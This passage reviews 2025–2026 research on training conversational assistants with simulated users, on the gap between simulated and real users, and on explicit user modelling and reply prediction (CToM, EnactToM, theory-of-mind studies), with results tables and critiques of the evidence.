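Here π is the assistant's policy, u₀ is the user's first message, z is what the user needs but has not said, τ is the whole conversation and R is its score. As in an assistance game, the score depends on z, which only the user knows.

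Training also needs something to write the user's side of τ. Simulated users can serve as the partner population, usually played by another language model that has a description of z. An assistant can model its user explicitly by stating what the user wants or believes and then using that statement to write its reply. The statement is ordinary text, so the assistant is not guaranteed to update it as Bayes' rule requires.

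None of the studies below tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest models they cover are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments with people used assistants that were either very small or built on models from 2024.

### Training with simulated users

CollabLLM, a 2025 method, simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewards replies that lead to a better outcome. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated user during training to test how much that choice matters.

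The training started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's older models. A language model summarised what the user in each conversation was trying to do. A simulated user received this summary, but the assistant did not, and each sent up to five messages. Two other language models, which could see the summary, then scored the conversation, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise the score.

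The simplest simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person. A second version opened with a real user's first message, and a third was given a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was fine-tuned on real users' messages. All four had 14 billion parameters, and the assistant had 3 billion.

The table shows how each assistant did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks with a checklist for each. The last column gives each assistant's score out of 100 in conversations with a simulated user. This user was fine-tuned on a separate set of real conversations, and no assistant had trained with it.

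| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Score with an unfamiliar simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 82.8 |

Simulated users with varied personalities are the closest thing here to a diverse partner population. Training with them worked better than training with plain role-play, but on WildBench the resulting assistant beat the one trained with real first messages only 51 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Imitating real users helped more. Using a larger model for the role-play did not help significantly, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised checklist satisfaction from 60.7 to 64.8 percent.

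Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people for writing tasks such as a blog post or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time, and to the one trained with plain role-play 57.3 percent of the time. They preferred the role-play assistant to the untrained one only 50.6 percent of the time, so training with role-play made no detectable difference to people. The study did not include the assistant trained with varied personalities, so its effect on people is unknown.

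Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar simulated user resembles cross-play and has a similar weakness. In that test, the role-play assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people liked the two equally. This may be partly because the same language models judged both the training and the test. The test ranked the three assistants that people tried in a plausible order, but it greatly overstated the benefit of role-play.

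In Overcooked, Fictitious Co-Play cooperated well with people without using human recordings. Recordings seem harder to replace in conversation, probably because a user can reply in far more ways than a cook can move, so a varied set of artificial partners is less likely to cover what people do. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that assistants trained with its specially trained simulators got the best WildBench results. Those assistants did even better when their reward came from the simulator instead of an outside judge. They had only 1.5 billion parameters, so neither study shows how much simulated users would improve a leading assistant.

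### How simulated users differ from real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users on coding and writing. For each conversation, a language model described how the user made requests, gave background, responded to answers and so on. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each:

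$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

P is the share of real users in each group, Q is the share of simulated users, and M is the average of P and Q. The result is zero if P and Q are identical.

Two sets of real users differed by only 0.03 in coding and 0.02 in writing. The closest simulators in coding, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by about 0.25. In writing, the closest simulator was UserLM-8b, a small model trained on some of the same conversations, which differed by 0.41. Part of the gap may come from the assistants, because the real users had talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model. People might also behave differently with a newer assistant.

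Most of the simulators behaved alike, so a designer who trains an assistant with several of them may get less variety than expected. Combining simulators with different habits brought the mixture closer to real users, although it cannot add a behaviour that none of the simulators shows. For example, if half of real users write short requests and half write long ones, a simulator that writes only short requests and one that writes only long requests are each unrealistic, but using each half the time gives the right mix.

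Objecting to a mistake may be one such behaviour. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks that usually use a simulated one. They compared these people with 31 simulators, many of them older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 0–100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

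The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once, show little uncertainty and quietly change course when the agent made an error, whereas people were more likely to push back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people, and the simulators rated the agents too generously. An assistant that trains only with such users gets little practice at recovering from a complaint. The comparison may understate the problem, since the people were playing assigned roles and had no real booking to lose.

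A simulator that is realistic in one setting can be unrealistic in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, matched real users as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations. But when it played a customer in Zhou and colleagues' tasks, it scored 46.9, far below most general-purpose models.

### Asking an assistant to model its user

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the explicit approach in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*. They built a burger-making version of Overcooked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Every 75 timesteps, a theory-of-mind module read the history of the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, which the agent used to adjust its behaviour. They analysed data from 68 people, who each played three games with this agent and three with a version that lacked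 the module. There were four groups, in which the person, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

The module did not significantly change the team's score. Participants' best scores averaged 181 with the module and 177 without it in the group that had no messages, and 169 with it and 176 without it in the group where only the person could send messages. But participants agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34), although nobody had told them which agent had it. Many judged understanding by whether the agent's actions complemented their own.

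Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested the module with a rule-based partner. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it, which they treated as proof that the module worked. However, each average came from only ten games, and the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The module may never have improved performance much with any partner.

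Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, reported much larger gains from a similar module in three other kitchens. The module used GPT-4o to infer what the partner knew, how they liked to work and what they intended to do next, while a smaller, faster model chose the agent's actions. The full agent averaged 121, 101 and 104, compared with 44, 23 and 9 without the module. But the human partner followed a fixed strategy, and each average came from five games. An earlier language-model agent without the module scored 99, 60 and 87, so the large gap may mostly reflect how badly this agent worked without a central part.

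In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving a model's theory of mind makes it a better conversational assistant. They tried four methods on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Two were prompts, one to take the user's perspective and the other to foresee what might happen and reflect on it. The other two were fine-tuning on theory-of-mind examples and reinforcement learning, which the researchers could apply only to Llama. The methods had raised both models' scores on standard tests, which consist of questions about characters in stories.

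In simulated conversations about maths, physics and moral questions, no method significantly improved the accuracy of the final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.2 to 83.4 percent with the best method, and Llama's fell from 71.4 percent to between 69.6 and 71.0 percent. Results on coding and document editing were no better.

The methods helped somewhat in conversations about emotional problems. In counselling conversations, each of the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but significant gain. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered Llama's ratings for ethics by up to 0.40 points.

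One hundred people then chose a personal topic, such as academic pressure, and talked about it for three rounds. In each round they ranked the replies from several versions of one model. They did not significantly prefer any version of GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). The reflection prompt produced GPT-4o's top-ranked reply 29 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the unmodified model and 25 percent expected by chance. A study of this size could miss a small preference but would probably detect a large one.

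Gong and colleagues tested the goal-oriented tasks only with simulated users, which they considered reliable enough. Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that reliability. If simulated users state their needs clearly and rarely object, an assistant gains little from inferring what they left unsaid. Gong and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence about emotional support than about help with a task.

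### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng and colleagues' assistant, CToM, uses its user model for a more specific purpose, which is to check drafts. It writes a draft, predicts how the user would reply, and revises the draft if it predicts a dissatisfied reply. It can do this up to three times before the user sees anything. It can also ask the user a question or submit its last draft as final.

During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including those the assistant discarded. The assistant learns from two sources at once:

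$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\eta\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\frac{1}{|u|}\log\pi(u\mid h,d)$$

The first term trains the assistant to improve the conversation's score, with a small penalty for the user's time and effort. In the second, u is the simulated user's reply, |u| is its length, h is the conversation so far and d is the draft together with any earlier drafts and predictions. This term is small when the assistant assigned a high probability to the actual reply. The weights η and λ keep the second term from dominating the first. Unlike the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent, CToM uses its predictions to choose what to do.

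The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a larger model from the same family simulated the user. The maths score is the percentage of problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of tests passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference document.

| Assistant | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
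| CToM without training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The assistants in the last two rows both draft, predict and revise, so comparing them isolates the benefit of learning to predict the user. The gain is 1.8 points in maths and about 4 in coding, only slightly more than the standard error of a single score. Training in prediction also helped in all three subjects when the researchers removed the penalty for the user's effort, which is more convincing evidence. With the penalty, this training reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8 percent in coding and 17 percent in writing.

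An assistant cannot learn by prediction what only the user knows, so it sometimes has to ask. After training, CToM never asked questions in maths and rarely did in coding, but about a third of its actions in writing were questions. This makes sense because the maths problems were complete, while the writing requests left out most of what the user wanted. Encouraging CToM to ask more often lowered its scores in all three subjects.

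No people used CToM, and its simulated user made some tasks easier than they would be in real life. In maths, the simulated user had the correct answer and could respond to mistakes, whereas a person asking for help often can't tell whether the answer is right. The assistant also learned to predict the replies of a single language model, and real users vary more. Seow and colleagues' rescue game showed that predictions of real people can be too inaccurate to help.

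### Reporting a belief and acting on it

CToM's predictions lead directly to revisions, but a language model can also describe someone's beliefs correctly and then fail to use that description. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks in a simulated household. Teams of two or more AI agents had to arrange objects, but each agent had different private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers asked each agent about its partners' knowledge, such as what state another agent thought the fridge was in.

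The tasks came in a standard set and a hard set. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, then recent but no longer OpenAI's latest. The table gives average results for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
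| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the seven models passed 45 percent of the belief tests on average. These figures use different standards, because the first requires three successes in a row. On single attempts, the models completed about 5 percent of the hard tasks, still far below their 45 percent on the belief tests.

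But the standard tasks show no such pattern. Both Gemini models completed more of them than their answers about beliefs would suggest, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both measures. The hard set also exaggerates the gap between answering and acting, because the program that wrote it took most of its examples from tasks that models had already failed to complete and did not select for failures to answer questions.

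The researchers examined 40 individual failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over which agent had which information. In one, an agent had information about which cabinet to use but shared it only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one. Every task had been solvable when all the agents shared their private information, so the physical work alone was not too hard. The partners were AI agents, and a human partner might have asked about the cabinet sooner.

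The results show that an assistant can state a belief in words and then fail to act on it. CLIPS uses its posterior directly to choose an action, but a language model may write "my partner doesn't know which cabinet" and still send its message to someone else. Researchers have to test whether the model uses what it has written, just as they have to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it.

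### When the user does the modelling

People also form ideas about what an assistant knows. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People improved with Llama even though it was right only 39 percent of the time on its own, less often than people working alone.

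The researchers had language models rate each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, meaning attempts to consider what the AI knew and write accordingly. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The interval for the difference between these two relationships only just excludes zero (0.02 to 1.26 in log-odds). The AI also gave better responses when a person showed more of this behaviour than usual.

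These results do not show whether the assistants had a theory of mind, or establish that the users' theory of mind caused the improvement. The ratings came from the users' own messages, and a clear, detailed message can produce a better answer even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length, spelling and similar features, but they acknowledge that the study is observational. They also suggest that people adapt to AI while current models do not yet adapt to people. The two models they studied date from 2024, so this may not be true of newer ones.

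The study suggests one reason why changing an assistant may make little difference to its users. GPT-4o alone was 32 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but the gap shrank to about six points when each worked with a person. If people can make up for much of an assistant's weakness at answering questions, they may also make up for its poor understanding of them, by explaining more or correcting it sooner. Researchers could test this by giving the same people assistants with and without a user model and comparing how much they had to explain and correct with each.
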